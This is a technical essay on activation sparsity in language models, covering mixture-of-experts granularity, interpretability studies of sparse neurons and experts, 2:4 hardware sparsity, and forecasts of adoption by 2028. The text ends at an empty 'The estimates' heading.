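Each neuron's gate value works like a router's weight, and its gate column works like the vector the router uses for scoring. Keeping only the neurons with the largest gate values is therefore top-k activation sparsity, and it is also equivalent to routing tokens to one-neuron experts, apart from details such as how the weights add up.

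Current models are far from having one-neuron experts. *SonicMoE* (2025) defines granularity as the length of a token's vector divided by the width of an expert. Granularity is 4 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, whose experts have 704 neurons, 2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 2.3 for V4-Pro. It would be 7,168 if V4-Pro's experts had one neuron each. DeepSeek gave the larger V4-Pro more experts than V4-Flash and also made each one wider, at 3,072 neurons against 2,048.

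### What stops experts from shrinking

The router has to score every expert for each token. In V4-Pro, scoring 384 experts takes about 2.8 million multiplications per layer, which is 0.6% of the number used by the seven active experts. If the same neurons were divided into experts 32 times narrower, with 96 neurons each, the router would do 19% as much arithmetic as the active experts. With one neuron per expert, it would have to score about 1.2 million experts and would do 18 times as much arithmetic as the active ones.

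Memory traffic rises as well. A chip has to fetch a token's vector once for each expert that processes the token, so a model with 96-neuron experts would need 192 fetches per token, compared with six for V4-Pro. Each expert also does less arithmetic with the data it receives. *SonicMoE* shows that the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic falls as experts get narrower or as the router activates a smaller share of them. Its kernels reduce the traffic, and their advantage over older kernels grows as experts shrink, so engineers can reduce this problem somewhat.

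Communication between chips also limits how small experts can be. DeepSeek calculates that V4-Pro does 6,144 operations for every byte it sends to an expert or back, which is enough to keep the chips busy while the data travels if the connection is reasonably fast. The figure is twice the number of neurons in an expert, so it would drop to 192 for an expert with 96 neurons and to 2 for an expert with one. This overstates the problem when several of a token's experts are on the same chip, because the token then needs to be sent there only once.

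Researchers are working on all of these limits. *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing* proposes a way to score fewer experts. *OmniMoE* (2026) uses "atomic" experts, each made of just two vectors, and reorders the work so that the chip handles all requests for the same expert together, which avoids scattered memory reads. Schug's one-neuron experts are another attempt. None of these designs has appeared in a leading open-weight model. Chipmakers are meanwhile making ordinary MoE more efficient. NVIDIA's Rubin, for example, has a feature that helps it fetch weights from many experts. That could encourage developers to use more experts, but those experts wouldn't have to be single neurons.

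### Sparsity throughout the model

In *Scaling Large Language Models with Fully Sparse Activations*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the input to every linear layer sparse, including those in attention, rather than introducing sparsity gradually. They use squared ReLU for the neurons and a top-k rule for the other inputs. Top-k blocks the training signal for every value it sets to zero, so they use a straight-through estimator, which passes the signal through as if the rule weren't there.

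They compared such models with dense ones at several sizes, numbers of training tokens and levels of sparsity. The gap in quality narrowed as the models grew, as Szatkowski and colleagues found for finished models, which is encouraging for very large models. The gap hardly depended on the number of training tokens, which eases the worry that longer training would expose a lack of capacity in sparse models, at least at the levels of sparsity they tested.

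Their other main result is less encouraging, because the gap grew nonlinearly with sparsity. If it grows steeply at the highest sparsities, it could be large at the roughly 99% sparsity that current GPU kernels need.

The same researchers estimated the best level of sparsity in *Q-Sparse* (2024). For a fixed number of parameters used per token, they found the lowest prediction error at about 46% sparsity with full-precision weights and 61% with 1.58-bit weights, which can each take three values. The second figure suggests that quantization and sparsity can work well together. But a model at 46% sparsity has only 1.8 times as many parameters as it uses per token, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an MoE model, has 33 times as many. MoE is a much more effective way to add capacity without adding arithmetic. Wang and colleagues also proposed a version of their method for batches that works in blocks, which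 makes it more like MoE.

### Sparsity inside experts

Developers could also keep experts at a convenient size and skip neurons inside them. The router would select experts with a few thousand neurons each, and the gate would then select neurons within those experts. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* does this by computing the gate for each chosen expert and running only the neurons with the largest absolute gate values. This method doesn't need a larger router or extra communication between experts.

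MoE even eases the batching problem for these neurons, because each expert processes only some of the tokens. In a batch of 512 tokens, each of V4-Pro's routed experts processes eight on average. If each token independently activated 5% of an expert's neurons, the eight tokens together would activate 34% of them. A dense layer with the same sparsity would use nearly all of its neurons across the full batch. The advantage shrinks in larger deployments, since with a batch of 4,096 tokens each expert would process 64 and use 96% of its neurons.

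*Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026) adds this kind of sparsity to the serving program vLLM, as a separate path for the experts chosen by the router. Developers therefore wouldn't need to build their own serving system, but part of each expert still runs densely. The paper also interprets low neuron activity as a sign that MoE models waste parameters, and suggests removing some neurons permanently. Doing that would replace activation sparsity with a smaller dense expert.

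The vLLM version processes active neurons in groups of 64 to make good use of the GPU. At 95% sparsity, one of V4-Pro's experts would have about 154 active neurons for a token, enough for two full groups and part of a third. One of Gemma 4's experts would have about 35, too few to fill one group. Neuron-level sparsity can skip less inside narrower experts.

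## How much more interpretable would sparse models be?

The best evidence that sparse neurons are easier to interpret comes from a very small language model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer transformer in which each feed-forward layer has exactly eight active neurons per token. A language model could describe those neurons far more accurately than the neurons of comparable dense models. The kinds of sparsity that developers might adopt to save money are mostly much milder, and few have been tested this way.

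### The Sparse Transformer study

Korznikov and colleagues used a plain feed-forward block with two matrices, ReLU and a top-k rule:

`y = W_out TopK(ReLU(W_in x))`

They trained 35 models, varying the layer width, M, and the number of neurons that stay active, K. M is the number of neurons in a layer divided by the length of the token's vector, which is 256. They tried seven values of M from 1 to 64, and for each one set K to 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit. Each model trained on about 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. The main sparse model has M = 32 and K = 8, so 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer are active (99.9% sparsity).

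The AutoInterp test checks whether a short description of a neuron predicts when it will be active. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, GPT-4o-mini reads the passages that activate the neuron most strongly and describes what they have in common. It then gets 20 new passages, ten that activate the neuron and ten that don't, and sorts them using only the description. The score is the share it sorts correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

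| Model | M | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | AutoInterp score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 32 | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, same width | 32 | 8,192 | None | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, same prediction error | 4 | 1,024 | None | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, narrowest | 1 | 256 | None | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |

GPT-4o-mini sorted about 17 passages in 20 correctly using the sparse model's descriptions, compared with 12 using those of the dense model that predicts text equally well. Width explains part of the gain, since widening the dense model from M = 1 to M = 32 raised the score by 0.10. Limiting the widened model to eight active neurons added another 0.20.

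The test may make sparse neurons look somewhat more interpretable than they are. A neuron in the sparse model is active for about one token in a thousand on average, so the ten passages that don't activate it will usually be about something quite different from the passages that do, and even a vague description can separate the two groups. Separating them is harder when a neuron responds to a large share of all text.

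The team also looked for circuits, meaning small groups of neurons that together produce a particular prediction. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a 98% probability. That probability was still about 94% when the team set all but 11 neurons to zero, but it fell to about 19% when they set only those 11 to zero. The 11 include neurons that respond to single words, one that responds to a character's hunger and some that promote "eat" directly. When the team set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

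Across 16 prompts, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce at least 95% of the original probability, although one prompt needed 49 and another more than 50. Some of the circuits are incomplete. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but removing them left about 90% of the probability, so the model has other ways of predicting the word. Korznikov and colleagues report circuits only for the sparse model, so their results don't show how much smaller its circuits are than those of an equally good dense model.

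In another experiment, they trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed body parts, verbs that follow "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. If this holds for whole models, a developer who distilled a readable sparse model into a smaller dense one would lose the readable neurons.

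### What the extra width costs

Restricting the number of active neurons makes a model's predictions worse, and adding neurons makes them better. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the prediction error L of their 35 models:

`L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)`

To keep L constant as K falls, M has to grow in proportion to K^(−0.4), because 0.015/0.038 is about 0.4. Cutting K from 64 to 8, a factor of eight, therefore requires about 8^0.4 ≈ 2.3 times the width. The team sees this as a sign that high sparsity might not have to reduce model quality.

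The figure of 2.3 is for making an already sparse model sparser, since a model with M = 16 and K = 64 is 98% sparse. The figure is higher when starting from a dense model. The dense model with the same prediction error as the main sparse model has M = 4, an eighth of the width.

Efficiency alone may not lead developers to build readable models, because the sparse model does about four times as much feed-forward arithmetic as its dense equivalent, even on software that skips every zero. It stores eight times as many feed-forward weights, and it has to multiply the token's vector by the whole of W_in to find its eight active neurons. That takes about 2.1 million multiplications per layer, compared with about 0.5 million for both of the dense model's matrices. A way of choosing the neurons in advance with little computation could change this. Korznikov and colleagues point out that MoE models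 already expand their width by 8 to 64 times without a proportional rise in computation, but those models avoid the extra computation by choosing whole experts rather than individual neurons.

The formula is also less precise than it looks. For the main model it gives a prediction error of 1.44, but the measured value was 1.466. That gap is less than 2%, but by the same formula, going from K = 64 to K = 8 changes the error by only about 3%. Width has so little effect on the error that a 2% gap is equivalent to a roughly 1.6-fold difference in width.

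Nobody has shown that any of this holds at scale. The main model has about 21 million feed-forward parameters and is limited to children's stories. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that it can't handle abstract reasoning, world knowledge or long-range dependencies. A leading model has to represent vastly more features, and eight active neurons per layer might be far too few for that at any practical width.

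### Features that hide

The softmax linear unit (SoLU), which Elhage and colleagues tested at Anthropic in 2022, made more neurons interpretable but seemed to hide some other features. SoLU shrinks small activations without removing them, and the next matrix can scale them back up with larger weights. A feature spread over many weakly active neurons can therefore survive.

A researcher who looks only at each neuron's strongest activations would miss such a feature. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that reducing activations can mask polysemantic neurons instead of eliminating them.

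Exact zeros prevent this, because a neuron with an activation of zero passes nothing on. But a neuron can still have a second meaning when it is only weakly active. Korznikov and colleagues describe one neuron in their model as marking the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising, as in "they saw something beautiful - a rainbow in the sky!" Its strongest activations fit that description well, but at a tenth of its peak strength it also responds to "that" in "she heard that her older brother, the prince, was feeling very tired" and to "It" in "It was foolish to throw the telephone away".

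### A second test, on chess

In chess, interpretability can be measured without relying on a language model's descriptions, because the true board position is known after every move. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained eight-layer models on written records of chess games. For each fact about the board, they found the neuron that best indicated whether it was true. The coverage score is the average F1 score of these neurons, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The reconstruction score measures how well the neurons recover the state of the board. The models in the table use the same number of parameters per token.

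| Design | Prediction error | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Dense, GeGLU | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| Ordinary MoE (Switch) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, designed for interpretability | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, better of two versions | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
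| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |

Among the dense models, ReLU and SoLU both did worse than GELU, which produces almost no zeros. This is evidence against the idea that switching to ReLU makes neurons readable. But in another comparison, Yang and colleagues found that imposing sparsity with ReLU or a top-k rule usually improved coverage, especially in larger models. The sparsest settings weren't always the best, and the right level was difficult to identify in advance. The two comparisons are hard to reconcile and suggest the effect of moderate sparsity is small or depends on other details of the model.

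GeGLU had the lowest coverage in the table, which matters because nearly all leading open-weight models use gated blocks. A gated neuron can have a strongly positive or strongly negative activation, depending on the sign of its up projection, so the same neuron can push the output in opposite directions. Activations in the Sparse Transformer are never negative, so its results might not carry over to a gated model with the same number of active neurons.

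### What ordinary neurons already offer

Sparse training would add less if researchers could already work with the neurons of ordinary models. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues published evidence that researchers often can. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a dense SwiGLU model, chooses verbs that agree with their subjects. For example, it should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They scored each neuron's effect on this preference, kept the highest-scoring neurons and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average.

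About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and circuits made of sparse autoencoder units were no smaller. Earlier studies had found ordinary neurons much less useful, for two reasons. First, many had examined the entries of the block's output y, which aren't neurons in the sense used here. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but nothing similar happens to the entries of y. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those entries. Second, earlier studies had used a less accurate way of scoring each neuron's effect, and a more accurate one closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

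The method also worked when the model had to identify which state a city is in before naming that state's capital. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that handled the step from city to state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting those neurons.

These results show that few neurons matter for a given task, but not that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron that helps choose between "is" and "are" might also respond to recipes and German surnames. These other meanings matter little to a researcher who already knows which behaviour to study and can write pairs of sentences that bring it out. But they make it much harder to tell what the model is doing when the neuron becomes active during an unfamiliar conversation.

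The 200 neurons in Llama can't be fairly compared with the 12 in the Sparse Transformer, because the tasks and methods were too different. Arora and colleagues found one set of neurons for many sentences in an 8-billion-parameter model, while Korznikov and colleagues searched for a separate set for each prompt in a tiny model. A fair comparison would apply the same method to a sparse and a dense model of equal quality, which is possible with the 35 models that Korznikov and colleagues have released.

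Sparse autoencoders do better in a study that measures meaning more directly. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) scores how distinctly each unit responds to different concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a dataset with 14 topics, Gemma 2 2B's own units averaged 0.41, while those of a large sparse autoencoder averaged 0.68. But the model's own units here were entries of the vector that passes between layers. Like the entries of y, they are a weaker baseline than feed-forward neurons, so the study doesn't contradict Arora and colleagues.

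Built-in sparsity also avoids a drawback of sparse autoencoders, which only approximate the model. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer of their sparse model and compared its units with the layer's neurons. The average similarity between each neuron's output weights and those of the closest autoencoder unit was only 0.47, where 1 would be perfect. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.71. Both had the right number of total and active units, which researchers wouldn't know for a real model.

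Arora and colleagues' result therefore removes part of the case for sparse training, because researchers can already find the neurons behind a known behaviour without the errors that come from translating them into other units. Sparse training could still make those neurons easier to describe, and the AutoInterp scores suggest that this gain could be large.

### Are the neurons inside experts clearer?

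Leading models already have one form of sparsity, MoE, so developers wouldn't need to be persuaded to adopt it for any interpretability benefit it brings. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) found that MoE models became more monosemantic as the share of active experts fell. However, these were toy models, far simpler than real language models.

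*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) looked for the same pattern in 12 dense and MoE language models. They chose 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and ordinary text, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise each concept from the activations of one to 64 neurons. If a single neuron works almost as well as 64, the model probably has a neuron for that concept. One neuron was often nearly enough in MoE models, whereas dense models usually needed more. The effect was strongest in models that ran the smallest share of their experts. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, also did clearly better on this test than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family.

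Herbst and colleagues' method favours MoE models in two ways. First, they used the best layer in each dense model and the best expert in each MoE model. This let them choose from 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B (48 layers of 128), but from a few dozen layers at most in a dense model. Second, they tested each expert only on the tokens its router sent it. The samples were balanced before routing, but the tokens that reach an expert may not be. If 95% of them contain the concept, a probe that labels every token as positive gets an F1 score of 0.97 without using any information from the neurons. So the results show that some expert separates a concept well, but not that a typical neuron in an expert has one meaning.

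The chess results agree with those of Herbst and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' ordinary MoE model, which runs two of eight experts, had higher coverage than any dense model in the table. It also had four times as many neurons in total as the dense models, which gave it more chances of having a good neuron for each fact. The extra neurons can't be the whole explanation, because designs with far more units did worse.

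Korznikov and colleagues disagree, stating that the active units of MoE models remain polysemantic. They cite a 2026 paper by Guo and colleagues on making experts more specialised. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a unit, since an expert with thousands of neurons could be polysemantic even if many of its neurons were not.

### Can whole experts be read instead?

If each expert had one recognisable job, researchers could follow a model's computation by noting which experts it used. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe hundreds of experts, and most of the descriptions scored above 0.8 in a sorting test similar to AutoInterp. One expert in OLMoE helps close LaTeX brackets, and another completes chemical names. Descriptions of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sparsest model they studied, scored highest.

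They also wrote new sentences that should activate particular experts in OLMoE, and in most cases the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. On sentences meant for other experts, the router didn't use the expert in 80% of cases, which they considered further support. This is weak evidence, because OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts for each token, so an expert chosen at random would be unused 87.5% of the time.

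Ye, Yuan and Sharkey reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026). They describe single experts as polysemantic, relying mostly on evidence from earlier studies, and propose following the sequence of experts that a token passes through. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon takes one kind of path when it introduces a type in Python code, another when it introduces a list or explanation, and a third when it separates hours from minutes. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, words for "overseas" in English and Chinese share a path.

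Paths are much more specific than experts. The main paths in gpt-oss-20b run through nine layers with 32 experts each, so there are about 35 trillion possible paths, counting only the highest-ranked expert in each layer. Tokens that share such a specific path are likely to have something in common, so we should expect most paths to have a clear meaning. Ye and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that paths group different words with similar functions, whereas other ways of dividing tokens mostly group copies of the same word. Still, a path reveals less than a circuit about how the model computes its answer, because it doesn't show what each expert contributed.

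*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) helps explain why researchers disagree. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three MoE layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. An MoE layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so they could calculate exactly how much each expert contributed to each autoencoder unit. At layer 30, 62% of the units depended mainly on one expert and another 23% on two. One expert was mostly responsible for Java and Android code, another for front-end web code and a third for geography and weather.

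Experts do specialise, but each one covers a great deal. Each expert at layer 30 has only 768 neurons, but it was a main contributor to roughly 9,000 of the autoencoder's units, out of about a million. If even a tenth of those 9,000 units stand for real features, the expert has more features than neurons, and many of its neurons probably have several meanings. "Java code" is a fair summary of such an expert, but a researcher can't tell from it what the expert did with a particular line. Zhuo and colleagues also needed a sparse autoencoder to learn this, so they haven't shown that experts are readable without one.

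### Experts designed to be readable

Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X to improve on ordinary MoE in two ways. Its experts use ReLU, and its router favours the experts predicted to have the fewest active neurons. Replacing GELU with ReLU in the experts cut the number of active neurons per token from about 4,091 to 166. On its own, this change raised the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829 but lowered coverage slightly, from 0.424 to 0.418.

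They also trained two small MoE-X models on ordinary text. The smaller model's neurons were about as easy to describe as the units of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and the larger model's were easier. On a standard collection of web text, the smaller model did slightly worse than an ordinary MoE model (a perplexity of 19.4, against 18.4), and the larger did slightly better (14.8, against 15.4).

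*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) divides each layer much further, into 262,144 experts. It builds them from a much smaller number of shared parts, so the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. Park and colleagues report that the experts are monosemantic. In the chess test, however, both versions of Monet had lower coverage than the dense GELU model. So did PEER, another design with a huge number of tiny experts. Yang and colleagues suspect that sharing parts prevents the experts from working independently. Chess is a narrow test, but the result is some evidence against the idea that MoE models automatically become easier to interpret as their experts shrink.

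### Rating the forms that developers might adopt

How much sparsity helps interpretability depends most on whether the model was trained with it and on how few units are active. Training with a sparsity constraint favours specialised neurons, while zeroing activations after training leaves the weights unchanged. The last column of the table is a judgement based on these two factors and the available tests.

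| Form | Did the model learn under it? | Units active per token | Has anyone measured interpretability? | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:4 sparsity on a finished model | No | 50% of the neurons it covers | No known test | Close to none |
| 95% target in some layers (Gemma 3n) | Yes | 5% in ten layers, all in the rest | No known test | Small, and limited to early layers |
| Squared ReLU (Nemotron) | Yes, without a target | About 7% of neurons in Nemotron-H-8B | No known test | Unclear, probably small |
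| ReLU with an L1 penalty | Yes | About 0.5% of neurons | No known test | Possibly large |
| MoE | Yes, for experts | 6% of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, with nearly all their neurons | Yes, with mixed results | Moderate |
| Top-k designed for interpretation | Yes | 0.1% of neurons | Yes, in a tiny model | Large there, unknown at scale |

Post hoc 2:4 sparsity is the easiest form to adopt on new hardware and the least useful for interpretability. The neurons respond to the same things as before, and the chip drops the weaker half of their outputs. Whether a neuron's output is kept depends on three adjacent neurons, which could even make a circuit slightly harder to explain.

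Gemma 3n and Nemotron are more interesting because they were trained with sparse activations and anyone can download them. Running AutoInterp on a few hundred of their neurons would take little compute. Until someone does, the nearest evidence for Nemotron is the chess result for plain ReLU, which was slightly worse than GELU's. Nemotron squares the ReLU output, which leaves the same neurons at zero but widens the gap between strong and weak activations, turning 3 and 1 into 9 and 1. This might leave less room for features in the weak activations. Gemma 3n's sparse layers are more like the Sparse Transformer's because they use a top-k rule, but they keep at least 410 neurons active, while the Sparse Transformer keeps eight.

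The L1 penalty is the most promising of the forms of activation sparsity that engineers developed for speed. Cetin and colleagues used it to train models with up to 2 billion parameters. With about 30 of 5,632 neurons active, these models are nearly as sparse as the Sparse Transformer. They describe the feed-forward layer as a memory in which the input selects a few rows to retrieve. The neurons would be easy to interpret if each row held one recognisable item, but Cetin and colleagues evaluated speed, memory use and quality, not whether the rows are recognisable.

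There are also reasons for doubt. These models use gated blocks, which did badly in the chess test. The penalty also favors using one neuron for two features that usually occur together, even though separate neurons would be clearer. Yang and colleagues tried an L1 penalty in their chess models but dropped it because it was hard to tune and didn't effectively reduce the number of active neurons.

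Developers therefore have the least commercial reason to choose the forms of sparsity that are most promising for interpretability. On an H100, sparsity has to reach about 99% before it saves a worthwhile amount of time. Readable neurons have appeared at close to that level, but the time savings there are modest, and the models tested for readability were wider than their dense equivalents and did more arithmetic.

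### The parts that stay dense

All of these forms leave part of the model dense. Each token has a vector, known as the residual stream, to which every attention and feed-forward layer adds its output. This vector is dense even in the Sparse Transformer. The model's five layers contain 40,960 neurons, which all add to the same 256 entries. Their output directions have to overlap, so the residual stream still has superposition even if every neuron has a single meaning.

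The overlap is manageable when few neurons write at once. In the Sparse Transformer, 40 neurons write to the 256 entries for each token, few enough for a researcher to list. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 1.3 million neurons across 61 layers write to the 7,168 entries for each token. That is far too many to read through, even though MoE has already excluded over 98% of the model's neurons.

Attention is dense in the Sparse Transformer too. Korznikov and colleagues extracted their circuits by setting neurons to zero while leaving the attention layers running. The circuit of 11 neurons therefore shows which features led to "eat", but not how the information about Jack's hunger moved from the start of the sentence to the end. Hardware that skips weak attention scores reduces how many earlier tokens each token uses, but doesn't reveal what information passes between them.

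## How likely is adoption by the end of 2028?

Some company will probably serve a leading model using the 2:4 activation sparsity that NVIDIA's Rubin chips support by the end of 2028, most likely in attention. A flagship model with very sparse neurons is much less likely, and a developer is very unlikely to make its flagship sparse to make it easier to interpret. "Adoption" could mean any of these, so the estimates below are for four checkable outcomes.

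- (A) A company serves a leading model to customers with 2:4 activation sparsity switched on at run time.
- (B) A developer releases a widely used on-device model that it trained with at least 90% feed-forward sparsity in some layers.
- (C) A developer documents a flagship model that it trained with at least 90% neuron sparsity, not counting neurons in experts that the router skips.
- (D) A developer adopts sparsity in a flagship, again beyond expert routing, and gives interpretability as a reason.

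A leading model here is one of the ten most capable available at the time, and a flagship is a major developer's most capable general model. An on-device model is widely used if it comes installed on a popular phone or laptop, or people download it at least a million times. Only events after November 2026 count. Gemma 3n would have met the on-device definition in 2025, but its successor appears to have dropped activation sparsity.

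### How long earlier changes took

The table shows how long five earlier changes took to go from first publication or hardware support to an early, well-documented use in a major model.

| Change | Starting point | Early use in a major model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated blocks with smooth activations | Shazeer's paper, 2020 | Meta's first Llama models, 2023 | 3 years |
| MoE | Google's sparsely gated layer, 2017 | DeepSeek-V3, 2024; Llama 4, 2025 | 7 to 8 years |
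| 8-bit training | NVIDIA's Hopper chips, 2022 | DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2 years |
| 4-bit training | NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, 2024 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 2026 | 2 years |
| 2:4 weight sparsity | NVIDIA's Ampere chips, 2020 | None known | 6 years so far |

The dates are approximate because developers of closed models may have switched earlier. Google had trained very large MoE models for research by 2021, but Meta's largest Llama model was still dense in 2024. Gated blocks spread faster than MoE, probably because they need only a few lines of code and run on ordinary dense kernels. Meta's OPT models still used ReLU in 2022, and PyTorch lists Llama, Mistral and Gemma among the later families that replaced ReLU.

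Number formats spread fastest. NVIDIA built them into its chips, and developers could often convert a finished model to them with little or no retraining. According to ServeTheHome, NVIDIA presented Rubin's sparsity at Hot Chips 2026 as the next step after 8-bit weights in 2023 and its later 4-bit format. If that comparison is right, 2:4 activation sparsity could be in wide use by 2028. Weight sparsity is a less encouraging precedent, since almost nobody used it despite the same hardware support.

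Sparse neurons trained into a model are more like MoE or gated blocks, because a developer has to choose them before training starts. The end of 2028 is six years after the lazy neuron finding of 2022, which is longer than gated blocks took to be adopted and shorter than MoE took. But the chance for a typical idea is much lower than the table suggests, because four of its five rows describe techniques that succeeded. Most proposed changes to the transformer never reach a flagship model, and Gemma 3n alone had two other changes, AltUp and LAuReL, that its successor seems to lack.

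### Why developers ignored 2:4 weight sparsity

Removing half of a model's weights does serious damage unless the model is retrained. *SlideSparse*, by Shao, Hao and colleagues, reports that Qwen3's reasoning accuracy fell from 54% to 15% after 2:4 pruning. Qin saw a similar drop in an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, which went from solving 55% of a sample of school maths problems to 3%. A version that other researchers had retrained on 13 billion tokens solved 63%, so retraining can repair the damage, but it has to be repeated for every new model.

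The format also saves less than half the memory, because the chip has to store the position of each value it keeps. With 8-bit numbers, keeping half the values takes 4 bits per original weight and storing their positions takes 1 more, for a total of 5. An ordinary 4-bit format takes about 4 bits and keeps every weight. On the three GPUs that Qin tested, dense layers quantized to 8 bits were also always faster than 16-bit layers with 2:4 weights. On the H100, the sparse layers ran at 74% of the dense layers' speed.

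Results on AMD's hardware are no better. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reports a median speedup of 1.06 times for a language model's linear layers on the MI300A, which is within measurement error. Simple pruning raised the model's perplexity from 6.39 to 231.

Some people did get 2:4 weights to work. Red Hat (2024) announced kernels in December that combined them with 8-bit numbers in vLLM. When Qin served the retrained Llama model this way, it wrote replies 16% to 18% faster than the dense 8-bit model, with no significant loss on the maths problems, and the gain for reading prompts was larger. vLLM and its companion tool, LLM Compressor, have both since dropped the format. The notice about the companion tool, in vLLM's *What is LLM Compressor?*, cites a "lack of hardware support and user interest", and the same page announces better support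 for 4-bit formats.

*SpenseGPT* (2026) describes 2:4 sparsity as widely supported by modern accelerators, so the complaint about hardware may refer to a change of format. Ampere and Hopper keep any two of four neighbouring values, but Blackwell's 4-bit mode keeps two pairs of adjacent values out of eight, as *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) explains. Suppose the four largest values in a group of eight are the first, third, fifth and seventh. The older rule keeps all four, but the paired rule keeps only two of them, along with their smaller neighbours. Qin found that the paired rule discards about one and a half times as much of a typical matrix, and that converting the retrained Llama model to it made the model unusable. A team that had retrained a model for one generation of chips therefore couldn't use the result in the fastest mode of the next.

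This history makes adoption of trained activation sparsity look less likely. A gain of 16% to 27% on an H100, with working software and no loss of accuracy, did not attract enough users for the feature to be kept. Cetin and colleagues gained a similar 20% from very sparse neurons, but their method also requires a specially trained model.

It is less discouraging for Rubin's activation sparsity, which needs no retraining and doesn't change the weights. According to *VR-SparseQuant*, Rubin's 4-bit mode also goes back to choosing individual values instead of pairs.

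### What could shorten the wait

The best reason to expect faster adoption than before is that developers are running out of lower-precision number formats. Qin calls the lowest precision that a chip can multiply its "quantization floor". Above the floor, lowering precision by one more step was always more accurate than adding 2:4 sparsity at the same memory use. At the floor, where that step isn't available, 2:4 weights made the linear layers 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. A developer that already runs 4-bit numbers on Rubin is at the floor and can't gain speed by dropping to two or three bits, so sparsity is one of the few remaining ways to get more arithmetic out of the chip.

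Demand for inference also favours sparsity. Tom's Hardware describes a shift from large training runs towards AI agents, which use huge numbers of tokens. NVIDIA said at Hot Chips that typical inputs had grown from 1,000–32,000 tokens to 100,000–400,000. The 2:4 format helps most when models process long inputs like these.

Data centres often can't get more electricity, so producing more tokens per watt is worth more than the money it saves on hardware. But sparsity isn't the only way to get more out of the same power. NVIDIA says that managing power and cooling better can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget, with little effect on performance. This doesn't require changing the model.

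Open software makes trained sparsity easier to try. Cetin and colleagues promised to release all their kernels under an open-source licence, so other developers wouldn't have to write them from scratch. AI systems that write kernels could make it easier still, especially on phones and laptops, where each kind of chip needs its own version. They would help less in data centres, because the wages of kernel engineers were never the main obstacle there and the same AI systems can also speed up the dense kernels that sparse ones have to beat.

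### What could lengthen it

Serving software built around dense experts and the fear of a failed training run mainly hold back trained sparsity. Sparsity applied at run time carries little risk, because the operator can switch it off the same day if it harms quality.

Larger gains from other sources could delay both kinds. NVIDIA (2026) claims that Rubin racks deliver up to ten times the inference throughput per watt of Blackwell, at a tenth of the cost per token. Even if customers get only a third of that improvement, engineers will spend the first year moving their models to the new system and making ordinary dense code run well, and they can put off a setting that adds perhaps 20%.

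Rival chips are another obstacle. Google serves Gemini mainly on its own chips, and other large developers use chips from several suppliers. A feature that only Rubin runs well is less attractive to a company that wants its model to behave the same way everywhere. On AMD's MI300A, the dense version was faster in all 43 cases tested when the chip had to compress the weights anew for each multiplication. Activations change with every token, so a chip without special hardware for compressing them would always have this overhead.

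### What people in the field expect

Engineers who work on sparsity are more optimistic than this history warrants, but they seldom give dates. On PyTorch's blog, the on-device AI company NimbleEdge wrote that sparsity was moving "from a research curiosity to a production necessity". Its two examples of models trained with sparsity were DeepSeek V3.2, which uses it in attention, and Gemma 3n. NimbleEdge develops software for sparse models, so it would benefit if the prediction came true. Cetin and colleagues hope their work will establish sparsity as a practical way to improve large models, and concede that earlier attempts "have yet to see practical adoption". Neither statement includes a probability or a deadline to check the estimates below against.

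### The estimates

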